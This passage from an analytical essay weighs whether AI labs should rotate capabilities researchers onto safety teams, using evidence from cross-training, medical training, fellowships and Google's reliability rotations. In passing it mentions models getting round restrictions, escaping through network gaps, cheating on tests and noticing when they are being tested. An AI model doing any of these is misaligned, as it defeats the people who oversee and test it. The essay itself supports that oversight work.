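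*The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance* (Sabella, 2000) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments. In teams of three, 135 psychology students flew helicopter missions on a computer after hearing about or watching their teammates' jobs. Their understanding of the team became more accurate, and this accuracy predicted how well they coordinated, but not how often or how well they helped a struggling teammate. Sabella also expected cross-training to matter more in complex missions and found that it did not, which fits poorly with the earlier result on workload.

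Other results are weaker. In *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and Kiekel (2000) tried to save time with a shortened version that taught only the concepts behind teamwork. Members of fully cross-trained teams learned the most about one another's work, but the evidence that they performed better was weak, and the short version had little effect. In Pryor's *Cross-training in virtual teams*, cross-training had no effect on performance, though it did affect transactive memory, a team's shared sense of who knows what. Pryor suggests that the training may have been too weak or may have overloaded people with information.

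Other methods may work better than cross-training. *Training adaptive teams* (2010) compares cross-training with standard procedural training and with "perturbation training", in which trainers disrupt the team's usual ways of interacting so that its members have to find new ones. In the experiment, 26 teams flew nine simulated drone missions, three of which contained novel problems. Perturbation training clearly beat both alternatives on two of those three, while cross-training had the highest average on the other. *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams* (2007), a meta-analysis, found that team training improved performance by a small to moderate amount overall, and that practice in coordinating and adapting seemed to contribute more than cross-training did.

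The difference between supervised and independent work is easiest to see in a hospital. In *Effects of Cross-Training on Medical Teams' Teamwork and Collaboration*, Hedges, Johnson and colleagues (2019) paired 12 trainee physicians with 12 trainee pharmacists for an hour of exercises. In half the pairs, each person watched a video about the other's task, then tried it on a simulated patient. The pharmacist put a breathing tube into the patient's airway, and the physician calculated a drug dose.

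Self-rated teamwork scores rose from 42.8 to 46.1 out of 54 in the cross-trained pairs and from 44.1 to 45.8 in the pairs who practised their own jobs. Only the cross-trained pairs' rise was statistically significant, but Hedges and colleagues compared each group with its own starting score and did not test the difference between the groups. Scores on a short knowledge quiz rose by about 14 percentage points in both groups.

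During the exercise, the pharmacists still needed a physician's help to position the instrument and see the vocal cords, and the physicians still checked with the pharmacists that they had put the right laboratory values into the equation. Each group briefly taught the other, which may be how the teamwork improved. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the pharmacists could now intubate patients alone. An AI lab could make a similar mistake by letting a researcher sign off on a dangerous-capability test because she had completed a safety posting.

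Some people also dislike taking on someone else's role. In *Authentic roles matter*, a study of clinicians in simulated emergencies, most preferred to practise their own jobs, and some acted comically when playing another. Highly experienced clinicians tended to be more positive about swapping. Some participants said they learned nothing from it, but one thought it helped people understand their own communication later.

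Cross-training seems to teach people how their teammates' work fits with their own, but it has improved team performance in only some experiments. Many of the participants were students, and the experiments used small teams on tasks where one person's mistake affected the others within minutes, whereas capabilities and safety researchers may go days without needing one another. A posting would therefore probably help most at a lab where the two groups already work on the same model at the same time.

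### Required safety training for doctors

Medicine offers evidence about required workplace training. The US council that accredits specialist medical training requires all residents (doctors learning a specialty) to take part in programmes on quality improvement and patient safety, according to *Engaging Learners Through Modules in Quality Improvement and Patient Safety* (Stewart, Lye and colleagues, 2016). Residents usually do this alongside their clinical work, so it is compulsory safety education rather than a full rotation. They also move between hospital departments, and those changeovers carry risks for patients.

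*Teaching Quality Improvement and Patient Safety to Trainees* (Wong, Etchells and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 41 such courses for residents and medical students. Only 27 of the reports included an evaluation. Most courses improved trainees' knowledge. Thirteen led to a local change in how staff delivered care, and seven significantly improved the process they aimed to change.

Wong and colleagues give those last figures as 32% and 17% of all 41 courses. Among the 27 with an evaluation, they are 48% and 26%. Even the higher figures show a steep drop from learning something to changing what happens on a ward. The true drop may be steeper, because teachers are more likely to write up a course that went well.

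Improving a clinical process, such as checking prescriptions before giving drugs, also doesn't guarantee that fewer patients come to harm. *What Do We Know About Contemporary Quality Improvement and Patient Safety Training* (Tsimtsiou, Pagkozidis and colleagues, 2025), a summary of nine earlier reviews, mentions gains in knowledge and in clinical processes, but no demonstrated fall in harm to patients. Such falls are hard to detect because one course reaches only a few dozen doctors and many other things affect their patients. An AI lab would have even less chance of detecting a change in the rate of rare disasters.

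The medical courses are often very short, which limits the comparison. Of the 74 courses that Tsimtsiou and colleagues found in publications since 2020, 38% lasted no more than three hours and 31% ran for at least a year. Only half included project work. A six-month posting could well do better than the average course because it would involve hundreds of hours of practice. Unlike a lunchtime lecture, it would also take the researcher away from her usual job.

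The longer courses look more like what a lab might want. *Using QI Methodology to Improve a Program’s QI Curriculum* describes a three-year programme in which residents take online modules and seven to ten short workshops, do a small personal project, and then lead a group project across several professions. Each resident also investigates a real safety event involving a patient treated by residents and presents the findings to colleagues. A researcher on a safety posting could do the same with a real incident at her lab. For example, she could work out why a model got round a restriction and present her findings to the people who built that restriction.

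Wong and colleagues found that success depended on having enough teachers who knew the material, fitting the training around competing demands, and getting trainees interested. Participants in some courses also complained that what they learned conflicted with how their hospital worked. A lab could easily reproduce all these problems. It might send a researcher to a testing team whose most experienced member has just resigned, while her old manager keeps asking for help with a training run. She might then learn a careful procedure for approving a model and see an executive skip it.

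### How long a strong researcher needs

Nobody appears to have measured how long an experienced capabilities researcher takes to become useful in safety work. The nearest evidence comes from fellowships that bring people into AI safety research for a few months under a mentor. One such programme, the independent MATS, ran for 12 weeks in summer 2026. It reports that 446 fellows took part over four years and helped write more than 150 papers, and that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 now work directly on AI safety or security.

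The Anthropic Fellows programme lasts four months and is open to prospective employees of the company and others. According to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work on safety full time. Fellows did not need a PhD or machine learning experience, and some came from physics, mathematics or cybersecurity. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and Anthropic made it a key part of the protections for some of its more capable models.

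If a physicist can produce publishable safety research in four months, a strong machine-learning researcher who wants to do it should be able to do so at least as quickly. She already knows how models learn and how to run experiments on them, and if she stays at her own lab, she also knows the computer systems and many of the people.

These results come from supervised projects, however. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. Fellows therefore skip much of the hardest part of research, finding a question that is both important and answerable. Anthropic said in an earlier call for applications that fellows would mainly use infrastructure outside the company, such as open-source models. Fellows could write a good paper without having to judge whether an unreleased model was safe to launch.

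Published papers are also a slow way to measure usefulness. In a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, about 77% of respondents from cohorts 4.0 to 7.1 had published something since the programme, compared with 36% from the two latest cohorts, who had had less time. A lab that judged a six-month posting by publications would underrate it. It would also push researchers towards projects that make good papers, when the testing team might much prefer that they repair its unreliable scoring scripts.

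The MATS survey also asked what had helped. Better research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, professional connections with 24, and a reference from a mentor with 21. MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter most, which is fair if one combines the résumé, connections and reference answers. A capabilities researcher at a leading lab hardly needs a better résumé, but she could still benefit from the connections, since knowing someone on the testing team makes it easier to ask an awkward question a year later.

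Selection makes both programmes look more effective than a compulsory posting would be. MATS offered places to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. The applicants had all chosen to spend months on safety, and many hoped to make a career of it. The alumni survey adds further selection, because people who are doing well are more likely to reply. A researcher required by her lab to go may be much more skilled than the average fellow but much less interested in safety.

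Technical strength may not be a good guide to who learns quickly, either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings across three cohorts. The ratings covered skill in the field, research execution, safety knowledge and commitment to the programme's mission. Each cohort had fewer than 70 people, and because MATS had already rejected the weakest applicants, the relationship could be stronger in a wider group. Still, a lab should expect some excellent capabilities researchers to be mediocre at safety work after several months, and it won't know in advance which ones.

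The supply of mentors is probably the tightest limit on how many researchers a lab can place on safety postings. MATS reports that 61% of fellows in one past programme said at least half the value came from their mentor. The programme now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. At that ratio, a lab with 20 researchers on safety postings would need about 17 mentors, all of whom would have their own safety work to finish.

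A reasonable guess is that a willing capabilities researcher could understand the safety team's work within a week or two and contribute under supervision within one to three months. The fellowships suggest that four months is long enough to complete a supervised project. They don't suggest that six months is enough to learn to work independently, which seems more likely to take a year or more for high-stakes testing. A three-month posting could therefore teach a good deal, but the lab would get little finished safety work from it.

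### What a newcomer could usefully do

AI systems now write much of the code at leading labs, so a newcomer no longer has to spend her first months learning the testing team's tools. She can describe a test to a coding agent and have a working version the same day. The agent is less help in judging whether the test measures the right thing. She might build an evaluation in which a model never seems to deceive its user, and miss flaws that an experienced tester would look for, such as the model being able to tell it was in a test or the scoring script counting every refusal as an honest answer.

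Some evidence suggests that coding ability was never the main difference between good and weak safety researchers. MATS (2026) found in three cohorts that a standard coding test predicted who got into the programme but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Because everyone who got in could code reasonably well, the result suggests only that other abilities mattered more above a certain level. Those abilities will probably matter even more as AI takes over more of the coding.

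The best tasks for a newcomer use what she already knows about training models and produce answers that an expert can check quickly. She could search a set of training tasks for ways a model might earn a high score by cheating. Having designed such tasks herself, she may spot loopholes that a safety specialist would miss. Reproducing a reported failure is another good choice, because it is easy to tell whether the model misbehaved again, and a failed attempt often shows that the original report left out something important.

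She could also read records of what models did while working unsupervised. For the first few weeks, an experienced colleague could separately read a sample of the same records and compare conclusions with her. If the newcomer marks 40 records as harmless and her colleague finds serious problems in six of them, she isn't ready to read them alone. These checks take some of the colleague's time, but much less than teaching her a whole research field would.

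Other work should stay with specialists. Deciding how much risk is acceptable before a launch requires knowledge of past tests and how they misled people. Researchers studying how to supervise systems more capable than humans may need months just to find a promising question. A newcomer should not lead the response to a serious incident either, although she could learn a lot by recording the timeline and checking which systems the model reached.

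### A reserve for emergencies

Rotation might be worthwhile even if each posting produces little safety work. A lab that had rotated many of its researchers would have a reserve of people who could help when a serious incident overwhelmed the permanent safety staff. Under OpenAI's alert rule, staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false, which leaves no time to teach anyone how the monitoring works.

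Research on teams gives this argument some support. In the radar experiment, cross-training helped only when the teams were busy, as they would be in an emergency. *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying* (Dijkstra, Renden and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 15 studies of teams under stress outside medicine. Stress tended to narrow people's attention to their immediate task and leave them unsure who was responsible for what. Four of the studies identified cross-training as a possible remedy. In one, which involved 54 student teams working under time pressure, cross-training gave members a more accurate understanding of each other's roles and reduced tension.

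Another study in the review found that, among 23 navy teams, people who had trained together did better in a simulated crisis. For a reserve, having trained together may matter as much as technical skill. During an emergency at two in the morning, it helps to know which colleague understands the network logs, and that she sounds alarmed even when a problem is minor.

However, the reserve's skills go out of date because safety tools and procedures change quickly at an AI lab. Suppose a lab has 200 capabilities researchers and keeps 20 of them on six-month postings at any time. Forty would complete a posting each year, for a total of 120 after three years. If what they learned stays current for about a year, the usable reserve would be only about 40 people, minus any who have left the company. The others would remember the general approach, but their access permissions would probably have expired.

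Members of the reserve would also have a conflict of interest, because, like researchers on call, they may want their own experiment to continue. Their knowledge of the model is valuable, but someone else should decide when it is safe to restart.

A lab that mainly wants a reserve could get most of it without six-month postings by giving willing researchers a few weeks of initial training, keeping their access up to date, and running a realistic drill with the safety staff every quarter. In the drone experiment, teams that trained with disruptions usually coped best with new problems, which supports this kind of practice. Researchers who had completed a posting would make good recruits for the drills, but a posting from several years ago is a poor substitute for recent practice.

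## Whether safety norms last and spread after people return

Skills fade without practice, while norms can fade because a person returns to colleagues who never shared them. A researcher on a testing team might adopt the norm of reporting every strange result because everyone around her does. She has kept the norm if she still follows it a year after returning to capabilities work, when a report may delay her team by two days. She has passed it on if teammates who never left start doing the same. Most studies measure only adoption, which is the easiest of these to observe. A rotation is of little use unless people also keep the norm, and supporters of rotations usually hope the norm will spread.

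### Factory workers who changed jobs and changed back

Seymour Lieberman's *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956) is one of the few studies that followed people into a new job and out again. In September and October 1951, Lieberman surveyed workers at a home appliance company. Over the next ten months, the company promoted 23 of them to foreman, and their fellow workers elected 35 as union stewards, who represent staff in disputes with management. In December 1952, he surveyed both groups again, along with similar workers who had stayed in their old jobs.

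The new foremen had become more favourable to management. They rated the company more highly as a place to work and thought better of its top managers and its incentive pay. The new stewards had become more favourable to the union and had come to believe that seniority should count for more than ability in promotions. The comparison groups' attitudes stayed stable.

The first survey makes the study valuable because it recorded what the foremen thought before they became foremen. Grant and Wall (2009) explain in *The Neglected Science and Art of Quasi-Experimentation* that earlier researchers had compared people who already held different jobs, so they could not tell whether becoming a foreman made someone pro-management or pro-management workers became foremen. Grant and Wall say only that Lieberman "partially eliminated" the second explanation, since the company did not choose foremen at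 random and may have picked people whose views were already shifting.

A recession and the union's elections then sent some of these people back to the shop floor. By 1954, eight of the 23 foremen and 14 of the 35 stewards were ordinary workers again, and Lieberman surveyed them a third time. The former foremen had lost most of their new attitudes. Before promotion, one of the eight opposed giving the union more say over work standards. Five opposed it as foremen, and one did after returning. Some views lasted better. Two called the company a good place to work before promotion, six did as foremen, and four did after returning. Those who remained foremen generally kept or strengthened their new views.

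The results for former stewards were less clear, partly because their attitudes had changed less while they were stewards. Stewards kept their factory jobs and did union work for a few hours a week, while foremen changed jobs completely. A full-time posting might therefore change a researcher's attitudes more than a part-time duty would, but more of that change could also fade when she returned.

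The group of former foremen had only eight people, so one different answer would have moved its result by more than 12 percentage points. The company had demoted these men, which gave them a reason to think less of management that a researcher returning on schedule would not have. The researcher would also know from the first day that she was going back, which Lieberman's foremen did not, so she may never adopt the testing team's outlook as fully as they adopted management's.

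### Returning to a team with other rewards

Lieberman's result is still worrying for rotations because researchers are meant to return to their old jobs. A researcher might spend six months on a safety team where colleagues thank her for finding faults. She then rejoins a team whose managers want a higher score on a coding test by Friday, and she notices that a model has passed some of the tests in a way she can't explain. If her views follow her job, she will gradually come to see investigating as a delay and the odd result as somebody else's problem.

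There are two reasons to expect the effects to last longer for researchers. A foreman's opinion of the union depends largely on his current role, whereas a researcher who has watched a model get round a restriction has learned a fact about models that remains true when she changes teams. She may also keep the practical skill after her enthusiasm has gone. If checking a suspicious result once took her a day and now takes half an hour, she is more likely to do it, even on a team that gives her no credit for it.

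Longer studies of workplace change give mixed evidence on whether gains last. Grant and Wall describe one by Campion and McClelland, who followed a financial services company that combined small clerical jobs into larger ones at five sites. At first the staff with larger jobs were more satisfied, caught more errors and served customers better. Two years later these benefits had mostly disappeared or reversed, with lower satisfaction, worse service and more errors. Campion and McClelland suspected that the early gains came partly from the attention managers were paying to the change. Safety gains from returning researchers could easily fade in the same way, since executives pay plenty of attention to a new programme in its first year.

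Effects can also appear late. In a study by Griffin, bank tellers performed no better six months after their employer enriched their jobs, but they did after two years and after four. A researcher may also have no chance to use what she learned until her team designs its next set of training tasks. A lab that surveyed her in her first week back would learn almost nothing about whether the posting had worked.

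A third study suggests that a change in attitude lasts when the change in work that produced it also lasts. Wall and colleagues followed a British factory that let groups of workers manage themselves, and checked on them after 6, 18 and 30 months. The workers kept their autonomy and remained more satisfied with the work itself, but their greater satisfaction with pay and conditions, which the new arrangement had not altered, soon wore off. In all these studies, the new way of working continued throughout. A posting ends after a few months, so unless the researcher's old team changes in some way too, her new habits have less to support them than the factory workers' satisfaction did.

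### Google's Mission Control

Google runs the closest known equivalent to a safety rotation in the software industry. Its site reliability engineers keep services such as Search and Gmail running, while developers on other teams build new features. Under a programme called Mission Control, developers spend six months on a reliability team, then return to their old work or transfer permanently. According to Newson (2016), in *Adventures in SRE-land*, the programme aims to increase the number of engineers who understand what it takes to build and run a highly reliable service at Google's scale. About half of those who rotate choose to stay in reliability work.

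That is an impressive figure for a job that includes on-call duty, but the participants had volunteered. Developers need their manager's permission to join, but they choose whether to ask. High Scalability's *How Does Google do Planet-Scale Engineering for a Planet-Scale Infrastructure?*, which records a talk by the Google director Melissa Binde, describes reliability engineers in general as "a volunteer army" with no draft. Half of a group of curious volunteers liked the work, which is little evidence of how many developers would like it if they were required to do it.

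Mission Control is also partly a recruitment scheme. In the Google Cloud Platform Podcast episode *Site Reliability Engineering with Paul Newson*, Newson explained that some developers come from companies where operations work has low status and little support, and they fear that being on call would take over their lives. Six months on a reliability team lets them find out that it doesn't have to. Participants who stay make the program a success as recruitment, but they don't take reliability norms back to their old teams.

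There may even be a selection problem behind the figure. Suppose ten developers do a rotation, and the five who care most about reliability stay. Their old teams get back the five who care least. Those five may still have learned a lot, but they are the least likely to argue with a colleague about a careless launch. A compulsory scheme that required everyone to return would avoid this, but it would send some people back to jobs they no longer want.

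In Container Solutions' *Jennifer Mace on How Google Does SRE*, Jennifer Mace, a senior reliability engineer at Google, says that developers who do go back to their old teams bring some expertise with them and can build reliability into a feature from the start. This is plausible, because a developer who has spent a night dealing with an overloaded server will probably ask what happens under heavy load while her team is still sketching the next feature and the design is easy to change.

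But neither Mace nor Newson reports any data on the teams that people returned to. To show an effect, Google would have to track outages or serious bugs in those teams before and after the return, and compare the change with that in similar teams that had sent nobody. Even that comparison would be flawed, because a manager who agrees to lose a developer for six months probably cares about reliability already.

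Newson's own rotation suggests that a person can adopt a team's outlook quickly, well before learning its skills. When he gave the podcast interview in July 2016, about two months in, he was not yet on call and said he did not understand the incident response process well enough to describe it. But he was already quoting the reliability engineers' unofficial slogan, "Hope is not a strategy", and explaining with evident pride how calm they were when things went wrong.

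Newson had also begun to work the way his colleagues did. Google was about to open a new group of data centres on the US west coast, and he wrote down the steps for revealing it to customers, mostly from what colleagues had taught him. More experienced people checked the plan, but Newson did not carry it out himself, because changes to a live service are a job for whoever is on call. That is a sensible norm, but a developer who returns to her old team can keep following it only if that team also has someone on call to make the change.

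His case is an odd test of whether norms spread, though. Newson was a developer advocate when he joined, not a member of a product team. He explained Google's cloud services to outside programmers and wanted to be able to talk to customers about reliability. If he returned to that job and kept everything he had learned, the benefit would appear mainly in his talks and blog posts.

#### How many people would return to each team

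It is hard for a rotation to spread norms quickly because few people return to each team at a time. In the lab from the previous section, 40 of the 200 capabilities researchers come back from a posting each year. If the researchers work in 25 teams of eight, the average team gets back one or two people a year. If half of those on postings chose to stay in safety work, as at Google, the average team would get back fewer than one.

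For the first year or two, a returning researcher would usually be alone or nearly alone among colleagues with the old habits. She might persuade them, especially if she is senior or well liked, but seven colleagues seem at least as likely to change her behaviour as she is to change theirs. A lab could improve the odds by sending two people from the same team, one after the other, so that the second returns to a colleague who has also done a rotation. Other teams would then wait longer for their turn.

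Google seems to rely on groups to move a culture from one place to another. *SRE Engagement Model*, a chapter of Google's handbook on reliability work, describes what the company does when one reliability team has too many services to look after. It prefers to split the existing team instead of building new ones from scratch, partly to "transfer culture". Each half then starts with several people who already share the same habits, whereas a researcher returning from a rotation would not have such a group.

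### Keeping a developer on call

Google's handbook also describes an arrangement in which developers keep doing some operational work, so the norms don't have to survive their leaving it. Once a service is open to all its users, reliability engineers do most of the work to run it. But Google advises the developers who built it to keep a small part of the operational work and incident response, so that they "don't lose perspective". The team might permanently include one developer in the on-call group.

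This developer gets much less exposure to reliability work than someone on Mission Control, but she gets it repeatedly. If a feature her team shipped on Tuesday starts waking people up on Thursday, she knows about it by Friday's meeting. A colleague who did a six-month rotation three years ago would have to hear about it from someone else.

An AI lab could copy this fairly easily by having each capabilities team send one researcher to the testing team's weekly review of strange model behaviour. She might recognise the training task that caused a fault and get it changed that week. She would learn much less about testing than a researcher on a posting, but she would not have to readjust to her old team.

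Mace doubts that on-call duty achieves much by itself. She told Container Solutions that if a company rewards a team only for new features, developers who are made to carry pagers will hate it, do the minimum and move on. In her view, they have no reason to become experts in reliability or to find out what has worked for other teams. Lieberman's former foremen fit her argument fairly well, since their attitudes tended to match the job they held at the time.

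Google therefore combines the duty with other incentives to design services carefully. Each service has an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure allowed each quarter. High Scalability reports from Binde's talk that developers can use the budget however they like, but cannot launch new features once it is gone. They have three exemptions, but to use one they must convince their own vice-president that the launch is necessary. If a service needs too much work to keep it running, developers must either give the reliability team more staff or do the extra work themselves.

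Mace gives an example of such a rule influencing developers without anyone changing jobs. One of her reliability teams offered to take over on-call duty, free of charge, for small services that followed a standard design. The developers had to fix enough bugs to keep the service above an agreed level of reliability. If it fell below that level, they went back on call, typically for a month or so, until they had fixed the problems. Developers who disliked being woken up therefore had a reason to fix bugs, even if their attitude to reliability hadn't changed.

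These incentives also make it harder to judge Mission Control. A product team at Google could be careful about reliability because a colleague came back from the rotation with good habits, because a developer is still on call, or because the team has nearly used up its error budget. An AI lab that copied the rotation without the budget might be leaving out the main reason teams are careful.

### Safety contacts inside ordinary teams

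Hospitals, software companies and university laboratories often ask one member of a group to look after safety alongside her usual job. These schemes provide evidence on whether one person can change her colleagues' habits, but not on whether people keep a norm after a rotation, because she stays in her group throughout.

#### Link nurses

An infection-control link nurse works on an ordinary hospital ward and acts as its contact with the hospital's infection specialists. She learns from them about subjects such as hand hygiene and catheter care, teaches her colleagues, and reports problems on the ward to the specialists.

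Sopirala and colleagues evaluated one such scheme at a US university hospital in *Infection Control Link Nurse Program* (2014). The hospital trained staff nurses for the role, set them clear goals and gave them further teaching every month. The main measure, the rate at which patients caught MRSA (a bacterium that resists many antibiotics) while in hospital, fell by 28%, from 0.92 to 0.67 cases per 1,000 patient-days. MRSA bloodstream infections fell by 41%, and staff cleaned their hands more often.

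Those outcomes matter to patients, and almost no other study of safety contacts reports outcomes that do. But the design is weak because Sopirala and colleagues compared one hospital with itself, using a baseline from January 2006 to March 2008 and an intervention period from April 2008 to September 2009. Serious MRSA infections were falling across US hospitals during those years, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Cases that patients had not caught in the hospital also fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. Without a comparison hospital, we can't tell how much of the 28% improvement was due to the nurses.

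Studies with better designs are rare. Ching and Seto (1990) used comparison wards in Hong Kong to test whether liaison nurses could get colleagues to follow a new guideline on urinary catheters, and reported better practice on the wards where these nurses taught it. This is useful evidence that a colleague can spread a specific practice, but weaker evidence about a general readiness to put safety first. Dekker and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on link nurses in acute hospitals and found 29 publications, few of which tested the effect on patients or on staff behaviour.

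A link nurse also has an easier message to pass on than a returning AI researcher would. Her colleagues already agree that infections are bad, know roughly how to prevent them, and can see whether someone has washed their hands, but capabilities researchers may disagree about whether an odd transcript matters.

#### Security champions

Many software companies appoint security champions, developers who promote secure programming within their teams and know whom to ask when they can't solve a problem themselves. Most of the evidence for this practice is descriptive. The Building Security In Maturity Model, a long-running industry survey of what companies do about software security, has found that firms with champions tend to score higher, but having champions is one of the activities the score counts. Companies that take security seriously are also more likely to appoint champions.

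Two studies of single companies are more informative about how a norm spreads. For *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning in Starting a Security Culture in a Software Company* (2021), Tuladhar and colleagues had a doctoral student work at a company as a software engineer for eight months. The development team became noticeably more careful about security during that time. The researchers attributed the change to developers with security expertise who worked with their colleagues on the company's own products, so that everyone could see how general principles applied to the code they were writing.

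If the same holds at an AI lab, a returning researcher will persuade few people by giving a talk about her posting. She would do better to sit down with a colleague and find the loophole in a training task he wrote last week. But the study had no comparison team, and the student took part in the work the researchers were observing, so the student's presence may have encouraged the change.

The other study is less encouraging. In *Can Security Become a Routine?* (2017), Poller and colleagues followed a software group for about a year after outside consultants tested its product for security holes and trained its developers. The developers took the findings seriously, repaired flaws, and became more skilled and more aware of security. But security did not become a regular part of how the group planned its work, which its managers continued to organise around features that customers could see.

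Neither study can show how often each result occurs. They do point to a practical difference, which is that in the more successful case the knowledgeable people were still there to help with the next piece of code.

#### Student safety teams

University chemistry laboratories are in some ways more like AI labs than hospitals are. Their researchers are young and ambitious, choose many of their own methods, and need results to advance their careers. In 2012, the University of Minnesota's chemistry department and its department of chemical engineering and materials science set up a Joint Safety Team with help from Dow. Its members were the laboratory safety officers, who were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers looking after safety in their own research groups.

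McGarry and colleagues described the scheme in *Student Involvement in Improving the Culture of Safety in Academic Laboratories* (2013). After students compared safety practices at the university with those at Dow, the team worked on compliance, awareness, resources and education. It encouraged people to wear protective equipment and to discuss safety in group meetings. Because the officers came from every group, no student had to be the only one in the building with a new habit.

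The evidence for improvement comes mostly from the departments' own surveys and observations, with no similar department for comparison. People who know that their friends are running a safety campaign may report better habits than they have. Serious accidents are too rare in two departments for a fall in their number to prove much. The scheme shows that researchers will do this work for one another and that departments can keep it going as students graduate, but not how much safer the laboratories became.

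An officer also has little power over the professor who leads her group, and he can quickly undo much of her work by walking through the laboratory without safety glasses.

### The direct manager

The best evidence that a workplace can change its safety norms comes from studies of supervisors. Dov Zohar's *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002) tested a simple method in 36 work groups at an equipment maintenance centre. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about their recent conversations with their supervisor and noted how often safety had come up. In the experimental groups, supervisors were told each week how often they had discussed safety. Their bosses saw the figures too and used them to make clear that safety had priority.

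Over about eight weeks, the share of conversations that dealt with safety rose from roughly one in ten to more than half in the experimental groups and did not change in the control groups. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs in noisy areas, and safety-climate scores rose. The improvements lasted into the months after the weekly feedback stopped, by which time Zohar had trained the senior managers to do occasional interviews themselves.

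Zohar and Gil Luria then used the method at three companies, as they report in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (2003). Again supervisors talked about safety more often, workers behaved more safely and climate scores improved. Zohar and Polachek (2014) randomly assigned supervisors to receive feedback or not. Two individual feedback sessions improved safety climate and safety audit results, while the control groups changed little.

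These studies have limits. Earplugs are easy to see and minor injuries are easy to count, but a research manager has no comparably easy way to measure whether her team takes strange results seriously. The follow-up also lasted only months. Still, the studies have control groups, and the last one used random assignment, so they provide much stronger evidence than anything published about Mission Control, security champions or the Minnesota team.

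The obvious explanation is that workers infer what the organisation wants from how their supervisor reacts. Suppose a researcher reports in a meeting that a model may be cheating on its tests. If her manager asks whether it can wait until after the launch, her colleagues learn that such reports are unwelcome, whereas if the manager asks to see the transcript, they learn that the reports are taken seriously. A researcher returning from a safety rotation can only set an example, and her manager decides whether people get into trouble for following it.

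That is a good argument for rotating managers before researchers. The lab with 200 researchers in teams of eight has only 25 team managers. If it sent five at a time on three-month postings, all 25 could complete one within 15 months, and no team would have to wait for a junior member to persuade her boss. Each manager would come back able to judge whether a reported problem was serious, and would have the authority to give someone two days to investigate it.

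The studies do not test that scheme, however. Zohar's supervisors stayed in their jobs, and they changed because they got regular information about their own behaviour and knew that their bosses were looking at it. A manager who returns from a safety posting to the same launch targets is in the same position as any other returning researcher, and Lieberman's foremen were managers too. Somebody less experienced would also have to run her team for the three months she was away.

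A lab could try the feedback first, because it is much cheaper than a rotation. Once a week, someone outside the team could ask a few researchers what they last discussed with their manager about a training run, and whether unexplained behaviour came up. The manager and her boss would both see the results. If the lab can also afford postings, a short one for managers followed by this feedback seems more likely to change a team's norms than a six-month posting for one of its researchers. The researcher's posting would still be the better way to build her skill.

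## When compulsory safety work becomes box-ticking

A lab that makes safety postings compulsory can easily record who has completed one, but it is much harder to tell whether the postings changed the lab's work. After a year, the programme's manager could truthfully report that all 40 researchers finished on time, wrote a final report and recommended the experience to colleagues, even if the lab had trained, tested and released every model exactly as it would have without the postings.

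A rotation is box-ticking if the lab can record the requirement as met although no decision, design or behaviour has changed. Whether the researcher enjoyed it doesn't matter. She may have loved her posting and given it top marks, but it was still box-ticking if it had no effect on her own work or anyone else's. If she got a badly designed training task withdrawn, the trip through the safety team was more than box-ticking, even if she resented every week of it.

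A sound check often changes nothing because nothing is wrong, which complicates the definition. A pilot who checks the fuel gauge and finds the tank full takes off as planned, but the check isn't box-ticking, because she would have stayed on the ground if the tank had been empty. The test is whether a bad result would have changed anything. A lab can rarely tell this from one posting, but it can from 40. Suppose each posting has just a 10% chance of turning up something that ought to change a test, a training task or a launch. The chance that 40 in a row turn up nothing is then about 1.5%. A lab with that record should suspect that its postings are missing problems before it concludes that its models are safe.

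### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes between two things. "Safety work" is any activity in an organisation whose main purpose is managing safety, such as an audit or a training day. "The safety of work" is the prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that although it may also prevent injuries, this is only part of its purpose.

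The critical blog post *smoke screen safety* lists four kinds of safety work. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves this to outsiders, administrative safety work sets rules and follows them, and physical safety work changes the environment in which people do their jobs. A researcher on rotation could do all four in a week. She might speak at a staff meeting about why testing matters, help write a summary for a regulator, fill in the release checklist, and close a network gap through which a model could reach the internet. Of these tasks, only closing the gap would by itself make an escape less likely.

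The other three kinds still have value. A lab that can't show a regulator what it tested may rightly get into trouble, and one team's lessons reach other teams through rules. The blog's author objects to the whole classification because it leaves out helping people tackle risk. That complaint is fair, since the scheme puts so much weight on categories of paperwork. Rae and Provan also make an argument about the purpose of safety work without measuring how much of it fails. Their distinction is still useful for a rotation because most of what a lab can count, such as hours, reports and completed modules, belongs to the administrative and demonstrated kinds.

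Safety work can become box-ticking even when nobody is forced to do it. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied people who do safety work for a living and had presumably chosen to. These professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and found physical safety work hard to do within their organisations. They often could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers put their own objectives ahead of the professionals' advice. If a lab's testing team works like that, even an enthusiastic researcher who joins it will learn to tick boxes.

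### Whether an order motivates people or annoys them

Volunteers are easier to teach than people who are required to attend, but they may not be the people a lab most needs to reach. Tsai and Tai, in *Perceived importance as a mediator*, repeat a common complaint among trainers that those who volunteer for a course tend to need it least. Busy people often don't volunteer at all. Gegenfurtner, Könings and colleagues (2016), in *Voluntary or mandatory training participation as a moderator*, describe a study of training on a digital simulator in which few people practised when it was optional, largely because they had no time during working hours. Adding a competition and publishing everyone's results barely helped. A capabilities researcher with a training run to finish is at least as busy, and so may not volunteer either.

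#### Evidence that compulsion signals importance

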